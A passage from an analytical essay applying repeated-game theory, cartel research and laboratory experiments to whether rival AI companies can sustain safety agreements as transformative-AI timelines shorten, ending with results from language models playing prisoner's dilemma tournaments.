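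*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) gives another way to reach this result. Suppose the companies need a year to learn about a breach and respond. They could treat their dealings as twelve separate games, one played every January, one every February, and so on. By each January, both companies know what happened the previous January, so each game works like an ordinary one with prompt detection. But its rounds are a year apart, so its discount factor is δ¹² instead of δ.

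Fudenberg and colleagues then consider lags of random length, including cases where some news never arrives. They show that, under certain conditions, players can still cooperate if they all delay responding until everyone has probably heard the news. But the proof relies on very patient players, and companies that expect the end soon would lose too much by waiting that long.

A random lag also has a simple version. Suppose that a breach comes to light with the same probability q each month. With the usual payoffs and perfect patience, restraint pays if

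q ≥ h/(1 − h).

To deter cheating, the monthly chance of discovery must be slightly higher than the monthly chance that the dealings end. If the median time until they end is one year, the chance of discovery must be at least 5.9 percent a month. A cheating company is in effect betting that transformative AI will arrive before its cheating is discovered.

With either a fixed or a random lag, the calculation assumes that the company gains every month until someone finds out. This suits a promise to test each new model, because every untested release saves time, but not a single theft of a rival's technology. A company that stole once might gain 2 immediately, earn the usual 3 a month until discovery, and lose 2 a month afterwards. With a one-year median and a one-year lag, the expected loss after discovery would be about 17.8, compared with a gain of 2, so the company would have good reason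 to refrain.

### What determines the lag

Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which experts submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He had expected that it would be best to be slow to retaliate, but the results favoured programs that answered a defection at once. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) concluded that arms control agreements can be stable only if each side can detect the other's violations before they accumulate. The book's best-known example is the trench warfare of the First World War, where soldiers on both sides often held their fire. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and a unit that shelled the enemy's ration wagons could expect to lose its own rations in return.

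*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) reviews more recent research with a similar result. When players in a prisoner's dilemma could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, shorter reaction delays led to more mutual cooperation.

For an AI company, the lag between a breach and its penalty includes the time it takes for an employee or auditor to notice the breach, for the news to reach people who can act on it, and for them to impose the penalty. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) models the second of these delays. Its players meet at several locations and can warn only their neighbours, so a warning may need as many rounds as there are steps between the two most distant locations. Similarly, a company that monitors its rival closely may still respond slowly if the evidence has to pass through a regulator, a court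 and a board before anyone imposes a penalty.

### A larger temptation

So far a breach has brought 5 a month instead of 3. Suppose it brings 21, perhaps because an untested system would win most of the market. The threshold rises to

(21 − 3)/(21 − 1) = 0.9.

If cheating takes a year to discover, restraint holds with a 20-year median, where the chance of lasting another year is 0.97, above the required 0.9. It fails with a five-year median, where that chance is 0.87. A cheating company gains 18 a month until discovery and loses 2 a month afterwards. With a 20-year median, its expected gain is about 213 and its expected loss about 670. With a five-year median, the expected gain is still about 203, because the company will probably get through most of the first year either way. The expected loss falls to about 152, because a shorter timeline mainly removes the later years, when the company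 would be losing from its breach.

The shortest median at which restraint can hold is the lag multiplied by a number that depends only on the payoffs. That number is 1 when the temptation payoff is 5, about 2.4 when it is 9 and about 6.6 when it is 21.

| Time to discovery and response | Shortest median, temptation 5 | Shortest median, temptation 9 | Shortest median, temptation 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
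| 1 month | 1 month | 2.4 months | 6.6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 14 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 4.8 years | 13 years |

Restraint depends on the size of the prize and on how the time to the end compares with the time to detection and punishment. A company with a one-year median timeline can have reason to resist a temptation of 21 if its rivals respond within a month, while a company with a ten-year median can have no such reason if its rivals take two years to respond. If everyone's timelines halve, inspectors can restore the earlier level of restraint by working twice as fast. If discovery is random, the monthly chance of discovery needed to give a company reason to resist a temptation of 21 is about 10 percent with a 5-year median and about 54 percent with a 1-year median.

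These figures apply when the prize for cheating arrives month by month and the cheater can still be punished later. If gaining the prize ended the game, faster detection afterwards would not help.

A temptation of 21 also makes taking turns at cheating more profitable than cooperating. With payoffs of 21 and 0, two companies that took turns would each average 10.5 a month, compared with 3 from cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that researchers often require mutual cooperation to yield more than taking turns at defecting. Lowering the betrayed company's payoff from 0 to −16 meets this requirement, because the average from taking turns falls to 2.5. The threshold stays at 0.9, because a company deciding whether to cheat does not consider what its victim gets.

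A player who thinks the partner is as likely to always defect as to reciprocate considers what it might lose as a victim. Perc and colleagues' threshold for such a player also applies when detection is delayed, with δ^L in place of δ. Mutual doubt raises the shortest workable median, and raises it most where betrayal is most harmful. For the original payoffs and a one-year lag, the median rises from 12 months to about 16. With a temptation of 21 and a loss of 16 for the victim, it rises from 6.6 years to about 12.5.

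The height of the threshold may matter even for companies whose discount factors are above it. In standard theory, a discount factor just above the threshold supports cooperation as well as one far above it. In *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, however, Bruttel found experimental support for the idea that two firms have more trouble keeping prices up when the threshold is higher.

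Harsher penalties can partly make up for a long detection lag. If a regulator could cut a company's payoff to −10 a month after discovering a breach, instead of 1, the threshold for a temptation of 21 would fall from 0.9 to 0.58. With a one-year lag, restraint could then hold even if the median time to the endpoint were only about 15 months. But penalties are limited by how much a company has to lose. In *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags*, Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita studied firms that collude to limit output and found that even the best available punishments fail to restore cooperation as detection lags grow.

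### Shorter horizons and bargaining

A shorter horizon makes an agreement harder to enforce, but it may make one easier to reach. In Fearon's model, two states must first settle on one of two agreements, and each prefers a different one. Delay hurts both, but each may hold out, hoping the other will give way. The longer the agreement is likely to last, the more each state gains from getting its preferred terms, and the longer it will hold out for them.

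The average delay in this model is inversely proportional to the discount rate. In one of Fearon's examples, states that discount the future by 10 percent a year take a year on average to agree, with about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. If a constant hazard raised the combined rate to 20 percent, the average delay would fall to six months, and the chance of agreeing within a year would rise to about 86 percent. AI companies or governments with short timelines might also haggle less over who gives up what.

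They would have less freedom over the terms, though, because uneven agreements are harder to enforce. Suppose mutual cooperation gives one company 4 a month and the other 2, instead of 3 each. The second company's threshold is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so with a one-year lag it needs a median of at least 29 months, rather than the 12 needed under an even split. If one company has a large lead and insists on better terms, the other may accept them and then have reason to cheat.

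Once the horizon is too short for any agreement to hold, the parties gain nothing by bargaining seriously. Fearon expects them to avoid talks, to discuss how they might monitor each other, or to sign vague commitments for political purposes. Shorter timelines could therefore speed up negotiations between AI companies as long as enough time remained to catch and punish a cheat, but beyond that point the companies would have no reason to negotiate seriously.

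## A rising chance of ending

If the hazard is constant, the expected time left stays the same however long one waits. Few beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive fit this pattern. Suppose a company head is sure that it will arrive within ten years and thinks each year equally likely. The hazard is 10 percent in the first year. If that year passes without transformative AI, nine equally likely years remain, so the hazard rises to about 11 percent. It reaches 50 percent in the ninth year and 100 percent in the tenth. The hazard rises even though the company head has learned only that transformative AI has not arrived yet. If each advance in AI also made the next one easier, the hazard would rise faster.

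When the hazard changes, the companies have to work out the expected number of later rounds separately for each round. Write h(t) for the hazard after round t and N(t) for the number of later rounds that players in round t expect. The next round takes place with probability 1 − h(t). If it does, it adds one round, plus however many the players will expect at that point:

N(t) = (1 − h(t)) × (1 + N(t + 1)).

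Suppose the hazard is 10 percent after the first round, 20, 40 and 60 percent after the next three, and 80 percent after the fifth and every later round. From round five on, the hazard is constant, so the expected number of later rounds is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Working backward, the expected number is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 in round four, 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 in round three, and so on.

| Round | Chance of reaching it | Hazard after it | Expected later rounds |
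|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 2.27 |
| 2 | 90% | 20% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 72% | 40% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 43% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 5 and after | 17% for round 5 | 80% | 0.25 |

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worthwhile only if a company expects at least one later round of cooperation. In rounds one and two, the companies expect enough later rounds, but from round three on, each would defect even if it expected its rival to go on cooperating. Both can foresee this in round two. They expect 1.52 more rounds but no cooperation in any of them, so neither has anything to lose by defecting at once. The same reasoning applies in round one.

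More elaborate agreements do not help. In round five, a company could at best hope that its rival would let it collect 5 in every later round. That would be worth 4 × 0.25 = 1 more than mutual defection, which only equals the smallest possible gain from defecting now (1 instead of 0). No rival would agree to collect 0 in every later round.

If the game has a constant chance of about 31 percent of ending after each round, the companies also expect 2.27 later rounds when they are in round one, but they can cooperate in every round. The average length of the game therefore does not determine whether restraint is possible.

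In theory, cooperation unravels even when the danger is far away. If the chance of ending were 1 percent per round for a hundred rounds and 80 percent after that, the companies would at the start expect about 63 later rounds, but cooperation would still unravel from round 101 back to round one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Becker and Cudd with the general point that backward induction works without a last round, as long as there is a round after which the chance of continuing stays too small to deter defection.

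### A known latest date

A company head who is sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years knows the latest date the two companies' dealings could end, though not the actual date. If both heads are sure of this, and that is common knowledge between them, cooperation unravels from year ten back to the present, however unlikely the dealings are to last that long.

The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this argument to a 1983 paper by Gregory Kavka and a more mathematical version by John Carroll. Carroll's *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987) concludes that cooperative equilibria do not arise in games of finite but indefinite length, and questions how much it matters that they arise in infinite games.

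The argument seems to cover almost every human relationship. In the encyclopedia's example, a shopkeeper named Jones can make at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so Jones and a customer named Smith can be sure that they will never make more than 10¹² transactions. If the argument applies to them, they must cheat each other today. The encyclopedia's objection is that the argument requires them to know too much. It assumes that players know the hazard in every round, so they must also know the exact round in which it first reaches 100 percent, and each must know that the other knows it. This is harder than naming some date by which the dealings must be over. Becker and Cudd's version has a similar requirement, since Smith and Jones must both be able to work out the day on which their future dealings become too unlikely to matter.

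That day can be remote. Suppose both companies' timelines follow a bell curve centred five years from now, with a standard deviation of two years, and each can respond to a breach within a month. The monthly hazard rises towards 100 percent, but it does not pass 50 percent until about 38 years from now. The chance that transformative AI will still not have arrived by then is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Cooperation unravels from that date only if the companies take that possibility seriously and share some 450 layers of knowledge about each other's reasoning. Neyman's result on tiny doubts about a game's length suggests that this chain of reasoning could easily break.

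*Repeated games with probabilistic horizon*, by Arribas and Urbano, gives a general test for whether cooperation is possible in games with a finite number of actions. The test takes the probability, as seen from the start, that the game will end in a given round, and divides it by the same probability for the round before. The result depends on what this ratio approaches far in the future. With a constant hazard of 10 percent, the ratio is always 0.9. With a bell curve, it falls to zero, and cooperation is impossible. The test therefore depends only on the distant tail of the timeline, which forecasters know least about.

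### Hazards that level off or fall

The critical hazard is (R − P)/(T − P), which is 50 percent with the usual payoffs. If the hazard rises but never passes this level, the companies always expect at least one later round and can cooperate throughout. They may also be able to cooperate if the hazard passes the critical level and then falls. The table gives an example of each case.

| Round | Hazard that levels off | Expected later rounds | Hazard that peaks | Expected later rounds |
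|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.58 | 10% | 3.99 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.87 | 20% | 3.43 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.33 | 40% | 3.29 |
| 4 | 45% | 1.22 | 60% | 4.48 |
| 5 | 45% | 1.22 | 40% | 10.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 1.22 | 20% | 16 |
| 7 and after | 45% | 1.22 | 5% | 19 |

In the first case, the companies expect 2.58 later rounds at the start, barely more than the 2.27 in the example where cooperation collapsed. Cooperation survives here because the hazard stops rising at 45 percent instead of 80.

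Benoît and Krishna use a similar contrast to argue that a game's timing alone cannot show whether it will behave like a finite one. In their example, the chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards one half without reaching it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets x. If x is 4, players who start out patient enough can sustain any outcome that the folk theorem allows, but if x is 5, they can only defect. This is because the expected number of later rounds falls towards 1, which is just enough to deter defection when it gains a player 2 (x = 4) but not when it gains 3 (x = 5).

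The critical hazard applies to one round, so its effect depends on how fast the companies can respond. Suppose the hazards of 10 to 80 percent in the original example are yearly. If the companies need a year to discover a breach, cooperation collapses as described above. If they can respond within a month, even the highest yearly hazard amounts to only 12.5 percent a month, so they always expect at least seven more months and can cooperate throughout. But if the temptation is 21 instead of 5, the critical hazard falls to 10 percent a month, and steady cooperation fails again.

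Someone might expect the hazard to peak and then fall if they think that current methods will either produce transformative AI within a few years or stall for decades. The years after the peak are unlikely to arrive, but there are so many of them that the prospect of reaching them can restrain the companies even in the most dangerous year. If the hazard is 5 percent in every round after the peak, cooperation can survive one round with a hazard as high as 95 percent. It can just survive two consecutive rounds at 80 percent, but not three.

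If the chance of ending peaks too high or stays high for too long, the companies also defect in the rounds before the peak. Suppose they can foresee a round in which both will defect because the later cooperation they could lose is worth too little. In the round before, they have only that same later cooperation to lose, and they are even less likely to reach it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They could still begin to cooperate once the peak had passed.

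This applies to a peak that everyone foresees. Salmi describes a result by Baye and Jansen for players whose discount factor varies at random and who learn its current value before each choice. They can cooperate when it is high and defect when it is low, as long as very low values are extremely unlikely. So a sudden alarm about imminent AI might interrupt cooperation without preventing it before the alarm.

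### Choosing how much to cooperate

So far we have assumed that each company can only keep the agreement or break it. Benoît and Krishna explain that if players have a finite number of actions and the one-round game has a single equilibrium, then in any other outcome at least one player can gain at least a fixed amount by deviating. Once the future is worth less than that amount, no threat can deter that player. But if players can choose how much to cooperate, they can make the gain from deviating as small as they like.

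Suppose each company chooses how much testing to do beyond the level that is best for itself. Doing an extra amount x lowers its own payoff by x² and raises its rival's by x. The loss is squared because a company near that level loses almost nothing by doing slightly more. In a single round, both would choose x = 0. If both choose the same x, each gains x − x², which is highest at x = 0.5.

| Extra testing by both | Gain from dropping it | Value of cooperation per round | Highest constant hazard |
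|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

As the companies do less extra testing, the gain from cheating shrinks faster than the value of cooperation, so small amounts of cooperation are possible even when the hazard is very high. With the original hazards of 10, 20, 40, 60 and then 80 percent, the companies can do the full 0.5 of extra testing in rounds one and two, about 0.41 in round three, 0.28 in round four and 0.2 from then on. The same hazards ruled out any cooperation when the choice was all or nothing.

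Cooperation of this kind can survive even if the hazard rises all the way towards 100 percent. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, found the exact limit for an important class of games. Let δ(t) be the chance that round t takes place if the round before it did, and suppose that this chance falls towards zero. Players can do better than repeating the one-round equilibrium only if

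½ ln δ(1) + ¼ ln δ(2) + ⅛ ln δ(3) + … > −∞.

Each term is the natural logarithm of a continuation chance, weighted half as much as the term before. The sum must be finite and negative. According to Benoît and Krishna, the result requires an inefficient one-round equilibrium, payoffs and best responses that vary smoothly with the players' choices, and a technical condition on the equilibrium.

The testing example shows where the halving weights come from. When the hazard is high, the most extra testing the companies can sustain in a round is the square root of the chance of another round multiplied by the amount they can sustain in that next round. The next round's amount contains another square root, and so on. The amount in round one is therefore

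δ(2)^½ × δ(3)^¼ × δ(4)^⅛ × …

Taking logarithms gives Bernheim and Dasgupta's sum, except that the rounds are numbered differently. The amount is positive only if that sum is finite.

The condition is easy to meet. The sum is finite even if the continuation chance falls tenfold every round, from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The condition fails if each chance is the square of the one before, as in 10 percent, 1 percent, 0.01 percent and 0.000001 percent. A bell-shaped timeline meets the condition comfortably, so it does not rule out cooperation when choices are graded in this way, though it does when they are all or nothing.

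But companies that meet the condition may still cooperate very little. With the tenfold fall, the companies in the example could sustain only 0.01 of extra testing in the first round. Small amounts of cooperation near the end matter more if a long, safer period comes first. Benoît and Krishna show that players who are patient enough can then build on the small threat at the end and come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

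AI companies make many choices that are matters of degree, such as how long to delay a release or how much computing power to devote to safety research. As the chance of ending rises, restraint in these choices should erode gradually, provided rivals can see small shortfalls. But a company deciding whether to seize power has no comparably mild option.

### Disagreement about the hazard

The unravelling also requires the companies to agree about the hazard, or at least to know each other's views. Suppose company A expects the original rising hazards, while company B expects a constant hazard of 10 percent and follows grim trigger. If A waits one more round before defecting, it gives up 2 now but gets 5 instead of 1 in the next round, if that round takes place. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the current hazard is no more than 50 percent, so A keeps the agreement for three rounds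 and breaks it in the fourth.

If both companies privately expect the rising hazards but each believes the other is the optimist, both cooperate for three rounds and defect in the fourth. If their pessimism were common knowledge, they would defect from the start. Salmi's players benefit from a similar gap in knowledge, because each knows their own latest date but not the other's.

However, one pessimistic company is enough to end cooperation if its view is common knowledge. Even if Company B is confident that the hazard will stay at 10 percent, it has no reason to cooperate from round five onward if it knows that A will defect from then on whatever happens. By the same backward reasoning as before, neither company then has a reason to cooperate in the earlier rounds. An executive who convincingly predicts an imminent end could therefore weaken restraint even among rivals who think the prediction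 is wrong.

### Cartels in declining markets

Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high. Each could win customers by undercutting the others, but holds back for fear of a price war. If the market shrinks by 20 percent a year, next year's cooperation loses as much value as if the market had a 20 percent chance of disappearing, so a declining market is roughly like a game with an approaching end.

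Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, modelled firms whose current and expected demand both change over the business cycle. A firm gains most by cheating in a boom, but in the model collusion is hardest in a recession, when the firms would lose little profit in a price war. At the same level of demand, prices should be lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

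To see why, suppose demand runs through the levels 1, 2, 3 and 2 and then repeats, and firms give next period's profits a weight of 0.7. Each firm's profit from collusion equals the level of demand. A firm that cheats doubles its profit for one period, then earns nothing afterward because of a price war. At level 2, a firm gains 2 by cheating, whether demand is rising or falling. The later profits it would lose are worth about 5.1 if demand is rising and 4.2 if it is falling.

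In an earlier model, Rotemberg and Saloner found that firms are often more tempted to cheat when demand is high. Firms in the model expect the same future regardless of today's demand, so a boom raises the gain from cheating without raising the later loss. In a race to transformative AI, both effects could make breaking an agreement more tempting, because the immediate gain might grow while the expected future shrinks.

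The prediction about falling demand depends on how the industry works. *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) found that the prediction reverses if production capacity is expensive enough. This exception might apply to AI companies, which must pay for data centres in advance. *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle* (Khan and Strathearn, 2018) extended Haltiwanger and Harrington's approach to include an antitrust authority. Its model also predicts more collusion in booms than in recessions.

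*Collusion Course* (Blumberg, 2022) describes research by the economists Takuo Sugaya and Mitsuru Igami on why some vitamin cartels of the 1990s outlasted others. The vitamin C cartel collapsed in 1995, after Chinese producers had commercialised a cheaper manufacturing method, more small producers had entered the market and demand had fallen. The vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene cartels faced neither a fall in demand nor outside competition, and they lasted until the authorities broke them up in 1999. Sugaya and Igami conclude that the vitamin C cartel might have survived if it had faced only the new entrants or only the fall in demand.

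Innovation can also shorten a cartel's expected future, which is a closer parallel to AI. Igami, Jeff Qiu and Sugaya note that firms in innovative industries find it hard to collude, because the chance to pull ahead by investing weakens their incentive to cooperate. Yet makers of liquid crystal displays, one such industry, ran a cartel from 2001 to 2006. The vitamin C producers also colluded for a time before their market turned. If they had all foreseen the collapse, strict backward induction would have led them to compete from the start. Either they did not foresee it or, like many people in long games with a known end, they did not reason that far back.

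## Experiments with known and random endings

When everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction implies that players should defect from the first round onward. In laboratory experiments, people seldom do this. They often cooperate for much of the game and defect shortly before the end. People usually cooperate more when the ending is random, though the size of the effect varies a good deal between experiments.

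### Fixed and random endings of equal average length

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether people cooperate more when another round is more likely. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increased first-round cooperation from 19 to 36 percent. In their 1983 experiment, cooperation was highest when the chance was 50 percent. Subjects in both experiments played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

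Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, reviewed these results and noted that a higher chance of another round also makes a game longer on average, so people might cooperate more simply because they expect more rounds. To separate the two effects, Dal Bó compared random endings with fixed ones. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was one half or three quarters, which gave games of two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, the games lasted exactly two or four rounds, and everyone knew it.

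The 390 subjects were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played anonymously on computers, had a new partner for each game, and earned about $19 on average. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each kind, when most of the learning took place.

| Length of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
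| Exactly one round | 10% | | | |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| Two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In the last round of the four-round games, students cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. In the fourth round of the games that ended at random, after four rounds on average, they cooperated more than three times as often. The gap was already 12 percentage points in round one, when both groups could expect the same number of rounds. Students did not seem to overestimate how long the randomly ending games would last. When Dal Bó asked subjects in an additional experiment to estimate the number of rounds, 93 percent gave the correct number or a lower one.

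These figures give a rough estimate of how much cooperation depends on an open future. About 10 percent of students cooperated when no later round would follow. In the first round of a four-round game, the share was 24 percentage points higher, although backward induction rules out cooperation there too. A random ending added another 12 points. Most first-round cooperation therefore remained when students knew the game would end after four rounds, but very little remained when they knew it would end after two.

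Dal Bó also tested whether the threshold matters, using two payoff tables. In both, a student who defected against a cooperator got 100 points and the cooperator got 10. Two students who cooperated got 65 points each under the first table and 75 under the second, and two who defected got 35 and 45. By the formula (T − R)/(T − P), cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.54 under the first table and 0.45 under the second, so an even chance of another round is enough only under the second. When students had that even chance, both cooperated in 19 percent of rounds under the second table and in 3 percent under the first.

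That is a striking response to a small change in payoffs. But when the chance of another round was three quarters, high enough for theory to allow cooperation under either payoff table, both students cooperated in only 21 percent of rounds under one table and 26 percent under the other.

### Practice

As students played more games, they cooperated less when they knew which round was the last, and somewhat more when each round had a three-quarters chance of being followed by another. In the four-round games, cooperation fell from 32 percent in the first game to between 15 and 21 percent in the last two. In the single-round games of the die-rolling sessions, it fell from 26 to 5 percent. With a three-quarters chance of another round, cooperation started at 40 percent and was between 42 and 54 percent in the last three games.

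Dal Bó suggests that people rarely face a clear last round in ordinary life. They learn early that their actions affect how others treat them later, and some may take time to adjust when this stops being true. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave subjects more time to adjust. Each subject played between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Where the chance of another round was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation declined with experience and settled at a low level.

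Practice can also lead people away from backward induction. When subjects play in almost continuous time and know exactly when the game will stop, they cooperate at first and switch sharply to defection near the end. With experience, they learn to switch later. In this setting, a fixed ending produces at least as much cooperation as a random one. This may be because defecting early gains a player little when their partner can respond almost at once.

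The result suggests that a known end date might do limited damage to restraint among AI companies while the date is still some way off and rivals can respond quickly. Dal Bó's two-round games are a better guide if each side has time for only one or two responses before the end.

### A game whose hazard jumps

In each of Dal Bó's random games, the chance of the game ending was the same after every round. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) included a game in which that chance jumps from zero to a high level. The 80 subjects, at Royal Holloway, University of London, each played one long game with a single partner. Mutual cooperation paid each player 800 points and mutual defection paid each 350. If only one player defected, that player got 1,000 and the other got 50.

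All the games lasted at least 22 rounds. The four groups, of ten pairs each, differed only in what the instructions said would happen after that.

| What students knew about the ending | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| The game stops after round 22 | 42% |
| The game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51% |
| After round 22, each further round has a 1 in 6 chance | 60% |
| After round 22, each further round has a 5 in 6 chance | 61% |

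Students with a 1 in 6 chance of continuing after round 22 could expect only 0.2 further rounds, and with these payoffs they needed to expect at least 0.44 to have a reason to cooperate. In theory, they should have defected in round 22 and therefore in every earlier round. But they cooperated 60 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the students for whom cooperation was an equilibrium, and their cooperation did not fall significantly as round 22 approached.

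This is the closest any experiment described here comes to a rising hazard. None of them raises the hazard step by step during play, so they don't test how people respond to an ending that becomes more likely each year.

The students who knew the exact end cooperated significantly less in each of the last three rounds, and the other groups had no comparable drop. But one of the ten pairs who knew the end cooperated in every round, including the last.

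Normann and Wallace found no statistically significant difference in average cooperation between the four groups. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2012). But each group had only ten pairs, and the pairs varied widely. In every group, at least three pairs cooperated at least two thirds of the time and at least three cooperated less than a third of the time. Even the gap between 42 and 61 percent could therefore be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that the ending makes no difference, but it is better evidence against complete unravelling, which would have brought cooperation close to zero in the first and third groups.

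The results are compatible with Dal Bó's. If a known end mainly affects the last three rounds, it will spoil most of a four-round game but only a small part of a 22-round one. Normann and Wallace's students also played just once, so they had no chance to learn from an earlier ending.

Normann and Wallace discuss an objection to all experiments with random endings, which they credit to Reinhard Selten and two colleagues. Subjects know that no experiment can continue for ever, so backward induction should apply to these games too. The argument from a known latest date has the same form. If subjects reasoned this way, Dal Bó's fixed and random games should have produced similar behaviour, but they did not. Similarly, a company head who is certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2050 might not see that date as a reason to break an agreement today.

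### Sensing an end that has not been announced

People may also expect an ending for which they have no evidence. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had subjects play against a computer program that followed grim trigger, and told them so. Subjects therefore knew what their opponent would do. The chance of another round stayed the same throughout a game, so if cooperating was the best choice in round one, it was still the best in every later round.

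Cooperation in the first round was higher than predicted, and it rose with the chance of another round. But some subjects cooperated for a while and then defected. Duffy and colleagues suggest these subjects may have been anticipating the end of the game. If so, they acted as if the game became more likely to end as it went on, although the chance was the same after every round.

Cooperation also declined in Dal Bó's randomly ending games. When each round had a three-quarters chance of being followed by another, cooperation fell from 46 percent in round one to 25 percent in round seven. Dal Bó attributes part of this decline to students punishing partners who had defected, and cooperation recovered somewhat in later rounds as some punishments ended. Punishment cannot explain the behavior of the subjects who defected against a program that never defected first. Similarly, a leader might become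 less willing to keep an agreement after several uneventful years because they feel that transformative AI must be due, even if they have learned nothing new about the technology.

In the experiment on different signals, Bruttel and colleagues gave players good but incomplete information about when the game would end. One player receives a signal equal to the true number of rounds, and the other receives a signal five rounds lower. So a player whose signal is 15 knows that the game will last either 15 or 20 rounds. If it continues into round 16, that player knows it will end after round 20, but the partner, whose signal is 20, still thinks it may last until round 25.

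Both players know that the game is finite, and each knows that the other knows this, but the exact end is not common knowledge. Defecting throughout is one equilibrium, and cooperating until the second-last round is another. Many subjects kept cooperating past the round given by their own signal. This fits Neyman's and Salmi's results, in which small gaps in shared knowledge keep defection from spreading backward. But such a gap may not be why the subjects cooperated, because people also cooperate when the end is common knowledge.

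### Agreeing beforehand

Most of these subjects could not talk to each other, but the heads of AI companies can. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) reports experiments on communication in a randomly ending game where cooperation was an equilibrium but risky for anyone unsure of the other players. Without communication, ongoing cooperation was below 1 percent. When subjects could exchange messages freely before the game, 95 percent cooperated at the start and about 80 percent as it went on.

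Vespa and colleagues then changed the discount rate so that cooperation was only just an equilibrium. Subjects could still exchange messages, but they no longer sustained cooperation. When the future is long enough to support an agreement, people often still lack trust that others will cooperate, and talking helps build it. Promises are much less useful once the future is too short. An AI agreement that depends on trust between leaders could therefore look robust for years, then fail quickly as the expected number of further rounds approached the minimum needed to sustain cooperation.

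### Language models

Researchers can have language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play thousands of rounds and ask for a reason at each move. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger. They used the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, under which cooperation requires that at least one more round be expected on average. The prompt stated the chance that the match would end after each round.

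| Chance of ending after each round | Expected later rounds | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 3 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the expected future fell below the threshold, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated more. Each tournament had five phases, and successful players received more copies in the next phase. In the 75 percent tournament, Gemini's share grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had no players left by the third phase.

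GPT-4o mini's cooperation in that tournament seems to have been conditional, judging by Payne and Alloui-Cros's own figures, although they describe it as unconditional. Three quarters of the matches ended after one round, so most of the model's choices were opening moves, on which it usually cooperated. When a partner had exploited it and the match continued, it cooperated again only about one time in six. It may simply have been insensitive to how long a match was likely to last.

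The older models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, differed in a similar way. As the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 percent, Gemini's cooperation fell from 63 to 47 percent, while GPT's hardly changed. A separate tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and all three companies' models cooperated more than 90 percent of the time.

The models' stated reasons fit their behaviour. In a sample from the 75 percent tournament, Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 146 of 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 percent chance that the game would end, then recommended cooperation because it might build trust in case the game went on.

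Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning helped determine the moves. The evidence is suggestive, but a model might produce a plausible reason for a move it would have made anyway. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as it progressed.

Some of the models' reasoning about time was poor. When the game had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, the Gemini models cooperated in 63 percent of the sampled decisions where they mentioned the horizon and in 82 percent of those where they did not. A player in that game can expect three more rounds on average, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who reciprocates. In one match, Gemini gave the 25 percent chance as a reason to favour short-term points and defected against a forgiving version of tit for tat. People could make the same mistake. An executive who hears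 that the end may be near might feel justified in breaking an agreement long before a calculation would support it.

### How far ahead a model looks

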